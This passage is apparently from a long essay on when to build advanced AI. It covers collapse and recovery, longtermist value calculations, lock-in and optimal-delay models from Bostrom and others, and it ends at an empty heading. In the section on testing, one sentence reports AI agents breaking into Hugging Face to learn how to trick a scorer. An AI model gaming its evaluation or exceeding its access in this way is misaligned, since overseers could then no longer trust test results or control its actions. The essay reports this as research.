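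Printing the most useful papers on acid-free paper and storing them in several countries would be cheap. Rodriguez's draft gives a precedent from after the first atomic test, when James Conant, Harvard's president, asked its chief librarian about preserving a record of civilisation. The librarian drew up a plan to microfilm 500,000 books, but they dropped it, partly because they feared news of it would cause panic.

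Nobody yet knows how to align a superintelligence. If civilisation collapsed soon, before anyone had built one, the survivors would therefore lose some promising early work on alignment rather than a solution.

### Would the survivors be more careful?

A society living among our ruins would know that a more powerful one had failed, and might be more cautious as a result. MacAskill doubts the effect would be large. He doesn't think the 1918 influenza pandemic made the world better prepared for Covid a century later. Others disagree, since experience of earlier epidemics may have helped scientists produce Covid vaccines quickly. Either way, the survivors of a nuclear war would have learned to fear nuclear weapons, but that fear wouldn't necessarily make them careful with AI.

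Our records could also make a rebuilt civilisation less careful. Historians would want to recover our technology, and so would investors, who would already know which inventions had made people rich. A society that knew AI had worked once might develop it faster than we did.

### Would democracy and open-mindedness return?

MacAskill expects survivors of a collapse to be less cooperative and open-minded. He also thinks today's world is unusually democratic, so rerunning history would probably produce fewer democracies. The philosopher Nick Beckstead raised similar worries in 2015. OscarD replies in *Would democracy and good values recover after civilisational collapse?* (2026) that MacAskill and Beckstead are both too confident.

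One of their arguments is that a war could destroy the democracies. OscarD points out that a nuclear winter would probably do least harm to Australia, New Zealand and southern South America, which are unusually democratic. This is a good answer for nuclear war, but a pandemic might not spare the same places. If Australia kept its parliament and most of its industry, the world would also have lost much less than a century of technology, so the most favourable scenario for democracy is one in which civilisation only partly collapses.

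If the collapse went deeper, people might have to invent democracy again. OscarD used the AI system Claude to list 74 major civilisations and judge how democratic each was. He found that democracy arose independently about four times, in ancient Greece, ancient India, the Iroquois confederacy and Tlaxcala in Mexico. He calls this weak evidence. If that rate is right, forty isolated societies would have about a 90% chance of producing at least one democracy. But to shape the AI transition, that democracy would also have to be among the first to industrialise.

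OscarD expects democracy to have an advantage after a collapse, because he thinks democratic institutions support long-run growth. Some historical evidence also supports his view. *Democratic Resilience*, part of a continuing review of research on collapse, reports that societies in which more people took part in government tended to recover better from disasters such as large volcanic eruptions. However, China has industrialised rapidly without becoming a democracy, and MichaelA notes that people have repeatedly and wrongly predicted that it would have to change.

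On values more broadly, OscarD suspects looters might do well in the first months, but communities whose members cooperated would do better over the following years. He also expects some moral lessons, such as the wrongness of slavery, to survive. He thinks a rebuilt civilisation would probably be democratic, though somewhat less so than today's, with values about as good as ours. MacAskill has conceded that the case for worse values isn't very strong, and that people have obvious reasons to be biased in favour of their own society.

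Good values would also have to return before advanced AI is built. In a comment on OscarD's post, Denkenberger warns that even a temporary decline could shape the values of advanced AI, which might then make them permanent. For example, a society that took 300 years to rebuild its technology and 400 to rebuild its democracy would have advanced AI for a century before it was democratic again.

### Could a collapse be a second chance?

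A collapse before anyone has built advanced AI is the only kind that could be a second chance, because the survivors' AI transition would then replace ours rather than repeat it. Suppose they have a 95% chance of recovering, and that we face a 17% risk of existential catastrophe if civilisation doesn't collapse. They would have to face a risk below about 12.6% to match our chance of a future:

0.95 × (1 − 0.126) ≈ 0.83

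This assumes that their future would be as good as ours. If their future were worth less than about 87% of ours, even a perfectly safe transition could not make up for the chance that they never recovered.

*Two tools for rethinking existential risk* introduces a calculator for comparing civilisations before and after a collapse, and gives a much more pessimistic example. Its author puts the chance of eventually spreading safely to other stars at 52% from today and 23% from a preindustrial state. On those figures, falling back that far would be more than half as bad for the long-run future as extinction. The author warns against taking the numbers too seriously, and other people's estimates were very different.

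The same kind of calculation could favour the survivors for anyone as pessimistic about our prospects as Yudkowsky and Soares, since almost any change would improve the odds. But they propose a treaty, which could give people more time without destroying libraries or killing researchers. If people used that time well, a treaty could provide most of the benefits a collapse might, including a more cautious society and a later start on advanced AI.

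In the nuclear war that OscarD imagines, the world's population soon falls below one billion. More than seven billion people would die, many of them from starvation, and the survivors would lose most of the people they knew. The evidence about fuel, old libraries and the origins of democracy falls far short of showing that their descendants would use advanced AI better than we would.

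## What does the date of advanced AI change in the very long run?

A collapse could delay advanced AI by a thousand years or more. If the people who eventually built it used it as well as we would have, many generations would still have gone without its benefits. On the impersonal view, though, the delay itself would hardly matter, because the future afterwards could last for millions or billions of years.

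Bostrom set out the calculation behind this claim in *Astronomical Waste*. He began with what delay costs. The Virgo Supercluster, the group of galaxies that includes our own, has roughly 10¹³ stars. With very advanced technology, a civilisation might get 10⁴² computing operations a second out of each star, and simulating a human mind might take 10¹⁷. The supercluster could then support

10¹³ × 10⁴² ÷ 10¹⁷ = 10³⁸

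simulated people at a time. If each lives for about a century, every century of delay costs 10³⁸ lives, which Bostrom rounds to 10²⁹ a second. For readers who doubt that a simulation could be a person, he repeats the sum with ten billion biological humans around each star. Delay would still cost more than ten trillion possible lives a second.

Galaxies last for billions of years, so even a very long delay in using them would waste only a small part of what they offer. If the future lasted a billion years and was equally valuable throughout, losing ten million years would reduce its value by 1%, which is about as bad as a 1% chance of losing everything. Bostrom concludes that cutting existential risk by one percentage point is worth a delay of more than ten million years.

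On the same assumptions, a twenty-year delay would lose 0.000002% of the future. At Ord's rate of roughly 0.1% a year, the risk of not surviving those twenty years is about 2%, so the expected loss from that risk is a million times the loss from the delay itself.

The result depends on giving distant lives the same weight as present ones. If each year counted for 1% less than the year before, pushing the whole future back by one year would make it worth about 1% less. Reducing risk by one percentage point would then justify a delay of one year instead of ten million. In *Shaping humanity's longterm trajectory*, Ord rejects this kind of discounting. He accepts that a dollar may do less good in a richer future, but sees no reason to count a person's happiness for less because they live later. He adds that people in experiments care little about when someone else receives a benefit.

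### The area under the curve

Ord pictures the future as a graph, with time along the bottom and the value of humanity at each moment up the side. The area under the curve is the value of the whole future, and a change to history is worth the area between the old curve and the new one. This works for any view that lets us add up value across time, but it leaves out rights and absolute rules.

He describes four simple ways to change the curve. An advancement moves the whole curve earlier, so that people reach every stage, say, a year sooner. A speed-up makes everything happen permanently faster, so that 101 years of progress take 100. A gain lifts the curve by the same amount at every moment, as saving a species might if its value depends only on how long it lasts. An enhancement lifts the curve by the same percentage at every moment, as a permanent improvement in a society's values might.

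The comparison uses an invented future of 1,000 years in which value rises steadily from 1 to 9 a year. The average is 5 a year and the total is 5,000. The last column stretches the same rise over a million years, for a total of 5 million.

| Change | Added value, 1,000-year future | Added value, million-year future |
|---|---|---|
| Advancement of one year | 8 | 8 |
| Speed-up of 1% | 40 | 40,000 |
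| Gain of 0.1 a year | 100 | 100,000 |
| Enhancement of 1% | 50 | 50,000 |

The advancement replaces one year at today's level of 1 with an extra year at the final level of 9, so it adds 8 however long the future lasts. The other three matter more in a longer future, as does reducing existential risk. Cutting a near-term risk from 20% to 19% raises the chance of survival from 80% to 81%, which increases the expected value of the future by 1.25%, the same as a 1.25% enhancement would.

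Delaying all progress by twenty years is the reverse of an advancement, and would reduce the total by 160 in either column. In the million-year future, an enhancement of one part in 30,000 would more than make up for that loss.

Real enhancements are hard to find, however, because most improvements would have happened eventually. Farming began independently in at least five parts of the world, so inventing it earlier would only have brought it forward. Delaying AI has a large effect on the very long run if it changes the chance of survival or changes something that later generations would not have changed anyway.

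### When the end moves too

The table assumes that humanity ends on a set date, as it might if the dying Sun or an asteroid destroyed it. In *On the Value of Advancing Progress*, Ord considers the possibility that people cause their own extinction, for instance by discovering a weapon that leads to it soon afterwards. Bringing all progress forward by a year would then bring that discovery forward too. People would spend just as long at each later stage of progress, but a year less at today's level. Ord compares this to skipping a good early song on an album that keeps getting better.

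In the 1,000-year example, a one-year advancement would be worth −1 instead of 8, and a 1% speed-up would be worth −50 instead of 40. A general twenty-year delay would be worth 20 instead of −160.

Ord calls himself a natural optimist and doesn't claim that progress is bad. His complaint is that the usual case for advancing it ignores the question of how humanity ends. There are several ways to rescue the case. One is to be uncertain about the end but hopeful about the years before it. If p is the chance that the end date stays put, v₀ is the value of a year now and v₁ is the value of a final year, then advancing progress by a year is worth

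p(v₁ − v₀) − (1 − p)v₀ = pv₁ − v₀

This is positive when p is greater than v₀ ÷ v₁. If the final years are ten times as good as the present, the chance of a set end date has to be above 10%.

The effect of an advancement might also wear off long before extinction. If a society that started late would catch up within a few thousand years, an earlier start would bring benefits in the meantime without changing the date of extinction.

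The sum changes much more if faster progress shortens a dangerous period. Suppose that every year at our present stage has a 0.1% chance of ending civilisation. Skipping one of these years would save 0.1% of the future, or 5,000 in the million-year example, and lose only one year at today's level. Trammell and Aschenbrenner had this kind of risk, a state risk, in mind when they favoured faster growth. A step risk, such as the first superintelligence, would just arrive a year sooner. Skipping a year would also avoid little natural danger.

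All of this concerns moving every kind of progress by the same amount. A society that postponed AI while its law, ethics and safety research carried on would be different when AI arrived. Ord extends Bostrom's idea of differential technological development to every kind of progress, and thinks such differential progress could greatly change how good the future is or how long it lasts. He also argues that if advancing everything together would be bad, but advancing moral and institutional progress would be good, then advancing the rest is probably worse than it looks, and it might be right to delay some science and technology.

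### What lock-in would carry forward

The date of advanced AI would matter for much longer if people could use AI to make their institutions and values permanent. In *AGI and Lock-in* (2023), Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman argue that this will become possible. They discuss artificial general intelligence (AGI), a slightly more demanding version of advanced AI. They use "lock-in" broadly, for any event that makes an important feature of the long-run future much less uncertain, including human extinction.

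An institution that wanted to last for millions of years would first have to keep its purpose from being lost. Written constitutions leave gaps, and their authors won't be alive to settle new cases. The institution could instead store a whole AI mind that understood its aims and consult it about anything new. It could protect the files by keeping several copies and, where they differed, using the version that most of them shared. If each copy of a piece of data had an independent 1% chance of corruption, the majority of three copies would be wrong about 0.03% of the time, and the majority of five about 0.001% of the time. Frequent checks would let the institution repair damaged copies before errors built up.

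The institution would also have to keep acting on that purpose. AI systems that learn from experience might slowly change their aims, so for important decisions the institution could restart the original version, which would not have drifted. It could also present the case to many copies in different ways and let them vote.

Finally, the institution would have to survive its enemies. Hitler's "Thousand-Year Reich" lasted 12 years because other countries defeated it, but a world government would have no foreign rivals. Many regimes have fallen when their soldiers changed sides, but a regime defended by loyal AI would not need soldiers. Finnveden and colleagues conclude that such an institution could last for at least millions of years, and plausibly trillions, unless it met a powerful alien civilisation.

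Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), by MacAskill, adds mechanisms that don't need a world government. People who no longer aged could hold on to power indefinitely. Parents and companies could design children and AI systems to share their values, which would end the generational turnover that has often allowed morality to change. Believers might edit their own minds so that no evidence could weaken their faith. And if star systems are much easier to defend than to attack, whoever claimed them first could keep them.

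The last case shows most simply how the date could matter. Imagine that two groups divide the stars in proportion to their power when settlement begins. The first group, with 70%, would achieve a tenth of the value its share could produce, and the second, with 30%, would achieve half. The future as a whole would reach

0.7 × 0.1 + 0.3 × 0.5 = 22%

of its potential. If AI came twenty years later and the second group then had 40% of the power, the figure would be 26%, an enhancement of 18% that lasted as long as the division did. But if its share had fallen to 20%, the figure would be 18%, and the loss would last just as long. A political trend that looks temporary to the people living through it could affect every later generation if AI arrived at the wrong moment.

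A government could rule for a million years without planning that far ahead at the start. MacAskill describes one that can keep power for ten years, uses that time to secure the next twenty, and uses those twenty to secure forty more. He calls this "lock-in escape velocity". After 17 of these doubling periods, the government would have ruled for over a million years. With a 95% chance of surviving each period, it would get that far about 42% of the time, and with an 80% chance only about 2% of the time. To last much longer, it would have to keep reducing its chance of failure from one period to the next.

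MacAskill expects events this century to remove about a third of the variance (a statistical measure of spread) in how valuable the future will be. He attributes most of that reduction to things other than human extinction or AI takeover.

A society could build advanced AI without locking in its main decisions at the same time. Finnveden and colleagues suggest institutions that resist all change except through a few processes that people endorse, such as democratic votes and moral reflection. If those institutions worked, a society that got AI too early could still improve afterwards, so there would be less reason to wait.

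### Would anything stay fixed for so long?

Holden Karnofsky has argued that this could be the most important century in history, but in *Weak point in "most important century"* he calls lock-in a weak point in his case and admits that his main discussion of it was "pretty hand-wavy". No government or moral code has yet lasted even 10,000 years, and rulers have often been confident that theirs would last.

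The technical argument also has a gap. Finnveden and colleagues are confident that institutions could store information and resist disruption, but less sure that AI systems would keep the same aims as they learned. They know of no convincing objection to complete stability, but they can't rule out every source of drift. Ending ageing might not help dictators much. They cite an analysis by Anders Sandberg, which found that the average dictator would have stayed in power only four years longer without ageing.

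Even if lasting lock-in is feasible, people may not want it. Finnveden and colleagues accept that perhaps almost nobody would choose to build an institution they could never change, and that most people might reach similar values after enough thought. A ruler who kept the power to reconsider would leave the future more open than one who gave a machine a fixed constitution.

MacAskill replies that past upheaval is weak evidence that upheaval will continue. A roulette ball moves unpredictably before it settles into one slot. Many of the things that have upset old regimes, such as death, invasion and new inventions, could stop. He also thinks rulers would find it hard to give up power, because power helps them protect whatever they value.

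Finnveden and colleagues add that a society with some fixed chance each year of entering a permanent state will almost certainly enter one eventually. At 0.1% a year, the chance is 63% within a thousand years. This is a reason to expect lock-in at some point, but not to expect it when AI arrives. If lock-in came eight hundred years after AI, a twenty-year difference in the date of AI might have little effect on what became permanent.

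### Surviving and flourishing

If lock-in is likely, a delay that makes society better could be worth as much as one that makes it safer. In *Should we aim for flourishing over mere survival?* (2025), MacAskill multiplies the chance that we avoid existential catastrophe by the value of the future if we do.

He uses an 80% chance of survival this century and a future worth 10% of the best feasible one, which gives

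0.80 × 10% = 8%

If the chance of survival is 80% and a surviving future would achieve 10% of the best possible value, the expected value is 8%. Removing every threat to survival would raise it to 10%. Raising the value of a surviving future from 10% to 12.5% would have the same effect, because 0.80 × 12.5% is also 10%. Perfecting the future without making it any safer would add 72 percentage points, 36 times the 2 points that perfect safety would add.

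The low starting value comes from the argument that the best futures are a narrow target. Someone who thought a surviving future would reach 90% of its potential would see more to gain from safety. The calculation also doesn't account for which improvement is easier. People know how to build air filters that help protect against pandemics, but nobody has a tested method for making the next million years 25% better.

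Even so, small improvements could justify a wait. If waiting twenty years carried a 2% chance of catastrophe, raising the value of the future from 10% to just over 10.2% would outweigh that risk, provided the improvement lasted.

*Beyond Existential Risk* (2026), by MacAskill and Guive Assadi, uses similar reasoning against Bostrom's Maxipok rule, under which people acting for the general good should maximise the chance of avoiding existential catastrophe. In their example, small terrorist groups have weapons that create a 1% risk of human extinction this century. A strong world government would remove the risk, but its permanent authoritarian control would make the future 5% less valuable. If a free future is worth 1, following Maxipok means accepting the government for an expected value of 1 × 0.95 = 0.95, when refusing it would give 0.99 × 1 = 0.99.

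The rule would work if nearly all likely futures were either close to worthless or close to some very high value. That might be true if every decent society gradually developed into the best one, but MacAskill and Assadi doubt this for much the same reasons that *Convergence and Compromise* gives. It might also be true if value had an upper limit that most surviving societies would reach. MacAskill and Assadi reply that the badness of suffering seems to have no such limit, since a hell with ten times as many victims seems much worse than a smaller one.

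A third possibility is that every other use of resources is almost worthless compared with the best one. MacAskill and Assadi are undecided about this, but point out that different groups could still divide up space. If one group controlled 30% of all resources and used them perfectly, the future would achieve about 30% of its potential, even if everyone else produced nothing of value. Raising that share to 31% would be a permanent improvement, though it wouldn't prevent any existential catastrophe. Their suggestions for making such improvements include changing the date of AGI and temporarily banning claims on resources in space.

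One commenter on *Against Maxipok*, a summary of the paper on the EA Forum, defends a weaker version of Bostrom's assumption, that most lock-ins that moved us away from the best outcomes would leave less than a tenth of the value we could otherwise have had. Such lock-ins would be existential catastrophes, so preventing them would already fall under Maxipok. If that is right, much of the dispute is about what to call a bad lock-in. But the commenter's argument doesn't apply to the case of the two groups dividing the stars, where a modest change in their shares altered the value of the future by 18%.

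### Can anyone foresee the effects?

Changing the date of advanced AI could have permanent but unpredictable effects. Ord notes that any large change, such as advancing progress by a year, would probably alter later history chaotically. Moving advanced AI from 2035 to 2045 would change who led the main governments and companies, and eventually which people were born. As far as anyone can tell, most of these effects are as likely to do good as harm, so there is reason to prefer one date only if it systematically tends to lead to better outcomes.

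Some people who accept this treat extinction as a special case because they think an empty world would stay empty, but MacAskill disagrees. If only humans died out, he thinks another species would more likely than not build a civilisation in the hundreds of millions of years Earth has left. He also gives about a 50% chance that aliens would eventually settle our region if nobody here did. If both chances were 50%, there would be only a 25% chance that the region stayed empty. Someone who expected the replacements to be as good as us should then value preventing extinction only a quarter as much as if nobody would replace us. To value it more, they would have to predict that humans would do better than the replacements, which is the kind of judgement they had ruled out.

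The same goes for AI takeover, since the AI systems would probably build a civilisation of their own. MacAskill sees no strong reason to judge that their civilisation would be worse than ours while declining to judge whether American or Chinese dominance would be better for the world. This is a fair challenge to sceptics who make an exception for AI takeover. A more thorough sceptic could accept it and conclude that we can't foresee the long-run effects of AI takeover either.

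Strong longtermism holds that the most important feature of our actions is their effect on the far future. In *The Case for Strong Longtermism* (2021), Hilary Greaves and MacAskill use examples involving existential risk to argue that people can influence the far future well enough for this to be true. In *Minimal and Expansive Longtermism*, Greaves and Tarsney distinguish the limited form of longtermism that the standard arguments establish from more ambitious forms, and don't decide which is more plausible. The standard arguments cover only part of the question of AI's date. Researchers can study whether another decade would produce better safety methods, but they have much less evidence about whether it would produce better values.

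The more waiting could change the future, the less sure a society needs to be that the change would be for the better. Suppose waiting twenty years would make the future either 10% better or 10% worse, would carry a 2% chance of catastrophe, and wouldn't change the danger from AI itself. Waiting is then worthwhile only if the chance of improvement is above about 60%. If the future could instead become 50% better or worse, a 52% chance would be enough, but probably no one can tell 52% from 50% on a question like this.

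## How long would it be worth waiting?

A society can't foresee most of what a delay would change, but each year it must still decide whether to wait another. Several researchers have tried to calculate how long it should wait. Their answers range from a few months to many decades, and in a few cases they find that it should never stop waiting. The answers differ mostly because the researchers count different things as disadvantages of waiting.

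### The last year worth waiting

The expected value of an AI transition at date T was

S(T) × (1 − P(T)) × F(T)

where S is the chance of surviving until T, P is the risk of catastrophe in the transition, and F is the value of the future without one. Suppose civilisation has the same chance h of destroying itself in every year before the transition. Taking the logarithm of the product and differentiating shows that waiting a little longer raises the expected value as long as

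F′/F + (−P′)/(1 − P) > h

F′/F is the percentage by which the value of the future improves in a year, and (−P′)/(1 − P) is the percentage by which the chance of a safe transition improves. If P falls from 20% to 18% in a year, the chance of a safe transition rises from 80% to 82%, an improvement of 2.5%. If better courts and treaties also make the future 0.5% more valuable, waiting a year yields a total gain of about 3%. Waiting is then worthwhile unless civilisation has more than about a 3% chance of destroying itself during that year.

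The examples below are illustrations with invented figures. P starts at 20% and falls continuously at a rate r of 10% a year. While F stays constant, the gain from waiting shrinks as P falls, because there is less danger left to remove. Waiting stops paying when

P = h ÷ (h + r)

| Yearly hazard h | What happens to F | P when waiting stops | Length of wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | Constant | 1% | 30 years |
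| 1% | Constant | 9% | 8 years |
| 2.5% | Constant | 20% | None |
| 0.1% | Falls 1% a year | 10% | 7 years |
| 0.1% | Rises 0.2% a year | No limit | As long as F keeps rising |

A hazard of 0.1% a year is close to Ord's estimate for causes other than AI. People now alive have roughly 40 years left on average, which corresponds to a constant hazard of 2.5% a year. So even if they have identical views about AI safety, someone who cares about the survival of civilisation should wait thirty years, while someone who cares only about people now alive shouldn't wait at all.

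Small annual changes in F greatly affect how long it is worth waiting. If society gets worse at using AI by 1% a year, it is worth waiting only seven years instead of thirty. If F rises faster than h, waiting continues to raise the expected value even after the danger from AI has gone, until F reaches its maximum of about 1. If F started at 0.4 and rose by 0.2% a year, it would reach 1 after about 460 years. Civilisation would have only a 63% chance of surviving that long, but the expected value would roughly double, from 0.32 to 0.63.

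The rule is based only on the immediate effects of waiting, so it can mislead. Suppose safety researchers need ten years to build a laboratory and then halve P in the eleventh. Anyone who applied the rule in the first year would stop waiting at once, although waiting all eleven years would be much better.

Damon Binder published a model of this kind in 2021. As Bostrom summarises it, Binder weighs the risk that builds up over time against the one-off risk from superintelligence, and the best time to proceed is when the proportional rate of safety improvement equals the background hazard rate. Binder treats every successful outcome as equally good, so his model is the special case in which F is constant.

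Binder also noticed that safety research could backfire. A government that feared destruction in a war might put h at 1.1% a year, which gives a limit for P of about 10%. If a new safety method cut P from 15% to 9%, the government might launch a system it would otherwise have held back. For humanity as a whole, with h at 0.1%, 9% would still be far too high.

### Forty years of life or 1,400

In his 2026 paper on timing, Bostrom uses the death rate of living people in place of the risk to civilisation. World life expectancy is about 73 and the median age is a little over 30, so he estimates that the average person has 40 years left. He supposes that superintelligence would give everyone the death rate of a healthy 20-year-old, about 0.07% a year, for as long as they lived. At that rate the average person would live another 1,400 years.

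If launching superintelligence now has a chance x of killing everyone immediately, it lengthens the average life when

(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

which is true for any x below about 97%. The threshold depends almost entirely on the medical gain. If superintelligence added only 20 years to the average life, it would be 33%. If superintelligence added no years at all but made life twice as good, Bostrom's formula would give 50%.

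These thresholds apply to a choice between launching now and never launching. When people can also wait for AI to become safer, the best moment to stop is when

P = (m₀ − m₁) ÷ (m₀ + r)

where m₀ is the yearly death rate before launch and m₁ is the rate after a successful one. Bostrom assumes that m₀ is 2.5%, or one in 40, because a constant rate at that level gives an average of 40 more years. The formula is nearly the same as h ÷ (h + r). The difference is that Bostrom subtracts the deaths that superintelligence wouldn't prevent, since hurrying can't save those people. Partly for this reason, and partly because he compounds the 10% fall once a year, he gets a wait of eight months where the invented example gave none.

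He then makes the model more realistic in stages. The table shows some of the resulting waits. Each column after the second keeps the change made in the one before.

| Starting risk and its yearly fall | All years count equally | Later years count 3% less each year | Life after launch is twice as good | Extra years have diminishing value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20%, falling 10% | 8 months | 2.6 years | None | 1.1 years |
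| 50%, falling 10% | 9.4 years | 11.3 years | 6.7 years | 8.4 years |
| 50%, falling 50% | 3.9 years | 3.9 years | 3.2 years | 3.6 years |
| 80%, falling 1% | 14.3 years | 75.8 years | 27.1 years | 31.7 years |
| 99%, falling 1% | 35.5 years | 97.0 years | 48.3 years | 50.1 years |

One of the published values looks like a misprint. For a risk that starts at 95% and falls 1% a year, Bostrom gives a wait of 14.3 years, the same as for a starting risk of 80%, but his formula gives about 31 years.

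It is worth waiting longest when the starting risk is high and falls slowly. If safety research is very productive, most of it is done within a few years, so a long wait adds little. Waiting for research that achieves almost nothing is hardly worthwhile either, unless the starting risk is extreme.

Discounting has such a large effect because most of the promised 1,400 years are far away. If each year counts 3% less than the one before, a 1,400-year life is worth only 1.8 times as much as a 40-year life, instead of 35 times. The threshold for launching now rather than never then drops from 97% to 44%, though it rises again if later life is better.

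The last column adjusts for risk aversion, since most people wouldn't bet their lives on a coin toss to double their remaining years. Bostrom takes the degree of risk aversion from health economics, and it is fairly mild. A guaranteed 1,400 years of life is still worth about 14 times as much as a guaranteed 40, so the basic threshold, without discounting, would fall only to about 93%.

The risk is still high after the best possible wait. In the version with all these adjustments, a risk that falls by 10% a year is still 20.6% at launch if it starts at 50%, and 21.6% if it starts at 99%. People who followed this advice would accept about a one-in-five chance of everyone dying. When h was the risk to civilisation, the same rate of safety progress led to a limit of about 1%.

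The best launch date also varies from person to person. Bostrom points out that people who are old, ill or poor have less to lose and less time to wait, so an earlier launch is in their interests. Giving extra weight to the worst-off would shorten the wait. He rejects the view that a life is complete at about seventy and that more years add little, which would lengthen the wait considerably. He argues that this view confuses age with the illness and loneliness that often come with it. He cites a study of hospital patients aged 80 and over, in which more than two-thirds would give up at most one month of a remaining year in exchange for excellent health.

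A later civilisation might have much less reason to hurry. If people found a way to slow ageing without advanced AI, fewer of them would die while they waited. In Bostrom's example, a 90% cut in age-related decline would make a fifty-year wait for safety research about as bad for living people as a ten-year wait would be now. The person-affecting case for speed depends mainly on how short our own lives are, so it might not apply to our great-grandchildren.

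### A pause near the end

The calculation so far assumes that P falls at a steady rate. Bostrom expects progress to be uneven, because researchers can't study the most dangerous system until somebody has built it. Before then, he assumes they reduce the risk by 5% or 10% a year. Once the system exists but before anyone deploys it widely, they can examine it directly and use its abilities to help. He assumes the risk then falls at 70% a year for about four months, 25% a year for the next year, 5% or 10% a year for five years, and 2% a year after that.

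Suppose the system is five years away and the risk is 50% today. If safety research cut the risk by 5% a year, it would be about 39% by the time the system was ready. The best pause in Bostrom's model would then last 1.3 years, the length of the two fast periods, and on his figures it would cut the risk to about 20%. If the risk today were 95%, the best pause would be five years.

Bostrom also lets people choose how quickly they reach the capability. In a scenario where it would normally take ten years and the risk starts at 20%, the best plan is to build the system at once and then pause for 1.3 years. He calls this approach "swift to harbor, slow to berth". But if the risk starts at 95%, then on his figures people should let the whole ten years pass.

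In the final version of the model, nobody knows how dangerous the system is. Its chance of causing catastrophe could be any of seven values from 1% to 99%, all equally likely at first, and researchers run a test each time they have reduced the danger by another fifth. A system with a 20% chance fails a test 20% of the time. Ignoring any improvement between tests, it would pass three in a row about half the time, while a system with an 80% chance would do so less than 1% of the time. Researchers can therefore use such tests to identify a terrible system, but can hardly tell a 10% risk from a 20% one.

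Testing lets people launch when the results are good enough instead of on a fixed date. In one scenario, this lengthens the average pause from 1.3 to 3.2 years and cuts the average risk at launch from 20.2% to 17.3%. In another, it shortens the pause from 6.3 to 4.2 years and raises the risk slightly, from 15.4% to 16.9%, because people launch sooner when a system keeps passing. The expected benefit rises in both scenarios. The model assumes that a dangerous system can't fake a pass, but OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face to learn how to trick a scorer.

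### Objections to Bostrom's calculation

Häggström objects that Bostrom considers only people alive today, and mostly their well-being rather than what they want. He thinks the average person wouldn't accept even a 1% risk of dying in an AI catastrophe in 2030 for a chance to live to 1,000. Someone who refused that risk would probably doubt the offer or care about something the calculation omits, such as what happens to humanity after them. Otherwise, they would be valuing all the extra centuries at about a hundredth of the life they already expect.

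Bostrom does discuss concern for other people. A grandmother might accept a later launch for her grandchildren's sake, but her grandchildren might want an earlier one for hers, and he thinks these preferences roughly cancel out. Häggström replies that he also cares about future generations, and no opposing preference offsets that concern.

He is most troubled that the paper says nothing about consent. He would want a solid majority of the world's population to agree before anyone builds superintelligence. In the paper's online discussion, a reader similarly objected that the surgery analogy seems to have a social planner decide for the patient. Bostrom answered that a patient can make the final decision and still want someone to work out the odds. That is reasonable up to a point, but a patient can refuse heart surgery, while nobody could opt out of a launch that might kill everyone.

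Another reader asked what would have happened if earlier generations had reasoned this way. Suppose people in 1400, with an average of 30 years left to live, had been offered a potion with a 5% chance of letting everyone live 1,400 years and a 95% chance of ending humanity. The potion offers an average of 70 years, so on Bostrom's simplest calculation they should have drunk it. We would then almost certainly not exist. Someone who fully accepts the person-affecting view can reply that this would have wronged nobody, since people who never exist lose nothing. Many others will take the example as a reason to reject the view, or at least to give it only partial weight.

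In his defence, Bostrom says that philosophers often work out what a view implies without endorsing it, as he did for the impersonal view in earlier papers. He added that governments behave more as if they wanted to benefit their present citizens than as if they cared equally about everyone who might ever live. His critic accepted this but said that caring less about future people is very different from being indifferent to extinction. The critic argued that almost any politician would regard universal infertility as a catastrophe, even if everyone now alive went on to live happily. A third reader pointed to survey evidence that people asked directly don't find extinction uniquely bad. Bostrom accepted that others might quote his paper as a simple argument for speed. Häggström thinks he should take responsibility for that, and calls his disclaimer about the impersonal view a "deniability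 clause".

Yudkowsky and Soares disagree with Bostrom mainly about the odds. If P is 99%, which is close to their view, and safety research makes no progress, then under Bostrom's own model it is never worth launching. Bostrom argues that even a misaligned superintelligence might not kill everybody, so the tolerable chance of misalignment could be higher than 97%. Yudkowsky and Soares would reject that premise too.

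Their plan to wait for researchers with enhanced intelligence can make sense even for people who care only about those now alive. Suppose P stayed at 99% for thirty years, then dropped to 10% when the new researchers solved the problem. Launching now would give the average person about 14 more years, and never launching would give them 40. Waiting thirty years would give them about 616, although at Bostrom's assumed death rate more than half of the people now alive would die before the launch. These figures are invented, and the result depends on a sudden breakthrough that nobody can guarantee. Bostrom's tables don't include such a case, because each assumes progress that is steady or fastest just after the capability arrives.

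### Growth, learning and speed limits

According to Bostrom, the economist Charles Jones (2024) studied when to switch AI off rather than when to switch it on. In his model, a planner decides how long to run an AI that speeds up economic growth but carries a constant yearly risk of extinction. The answer depends heavily on how quickly extra income loses its value as people get richer.

A much simplified version shows why. Suppose AI makes incomes grow by 10% a year at a 1% yearly risk of extinction, and a year of life is worth 6 units today. If every 10% rise in income adds 0.1 units to that value, people should keep the AI running until a year is worth 10 units. After that, the expected loss from a 1% risk of extinction is greater than the gain from another year of growth. Reaching that point takes 40 years and carries a 33% chance of extinction. If instead a year is worth 7 minus 1/c, where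 c is income compared with today's, its value can never exceed 7 units however much incomes grow. People should then stop after about four and a half years, with a total risk of about 4%.

Jones also found that people should accept far more risk if the AI reduces mortality. The value of longer life isn't limited in the same way, since even someone who is already rich gains a full year's value from each added year. Bostrom's thresholds are large for the same reason.

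Acemoglu and Lensman (2024) consider how fast to adopt a new technology while society is still learning about its harms. In *Technology Speed Limits*, Koh and Sanguanmoo (2026) classify this as learning by waiting and combine it with learning by doing, in which people learn about a technology by using more of it.

Waiting to learn is valuable mainly when people can't undo a mistake. For example, suppose a technology has a 60% chance of being good, which would bring 10 units of benefit a year for ten years, and a 40% chance of being bad, which would do 10 units of harm a year over the same period. After one year, people will know which it is. Deploying it now and permanently has an expected value of 20. Waiting a year and deploying it only if it is good has an expected value of 54. But if people could withdraw a bad technology after the first year, deploying it now would have an expected value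 of 56, slightly more than waiting.

In Koh and Sanguanmoo's model, deployment is irreversible, and the company in charge may gain more than society from success or suffer less from failure. The regulator doesn't know what the company has learned or exactly what it wants. Koh and Sanguanmoo prove that the policy with the best worst-case result is an "adaptive speed limit", a cap on how far the company may scale up the technology by each date. The regulator adjusts the cap as public evidence comes in, and the company may always go more slowly. A company that worries less than society will usually slow down only when it has learned something alarming, so its caution benefits everyone. They also show that a speed limit is the only policy with this guarantee that a regulator would have no reason to replace halfway through.

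With a speed limit of this kind, unlike a fixed waiting period, a society might let companies expand quickly after a year of reassuring evidence and not at all after a year of bad news. But the proof assumes that the regulator shares society's interests, and the policy that does best in the worst case may not do best on average.

### A limit on danger and a limit on delay

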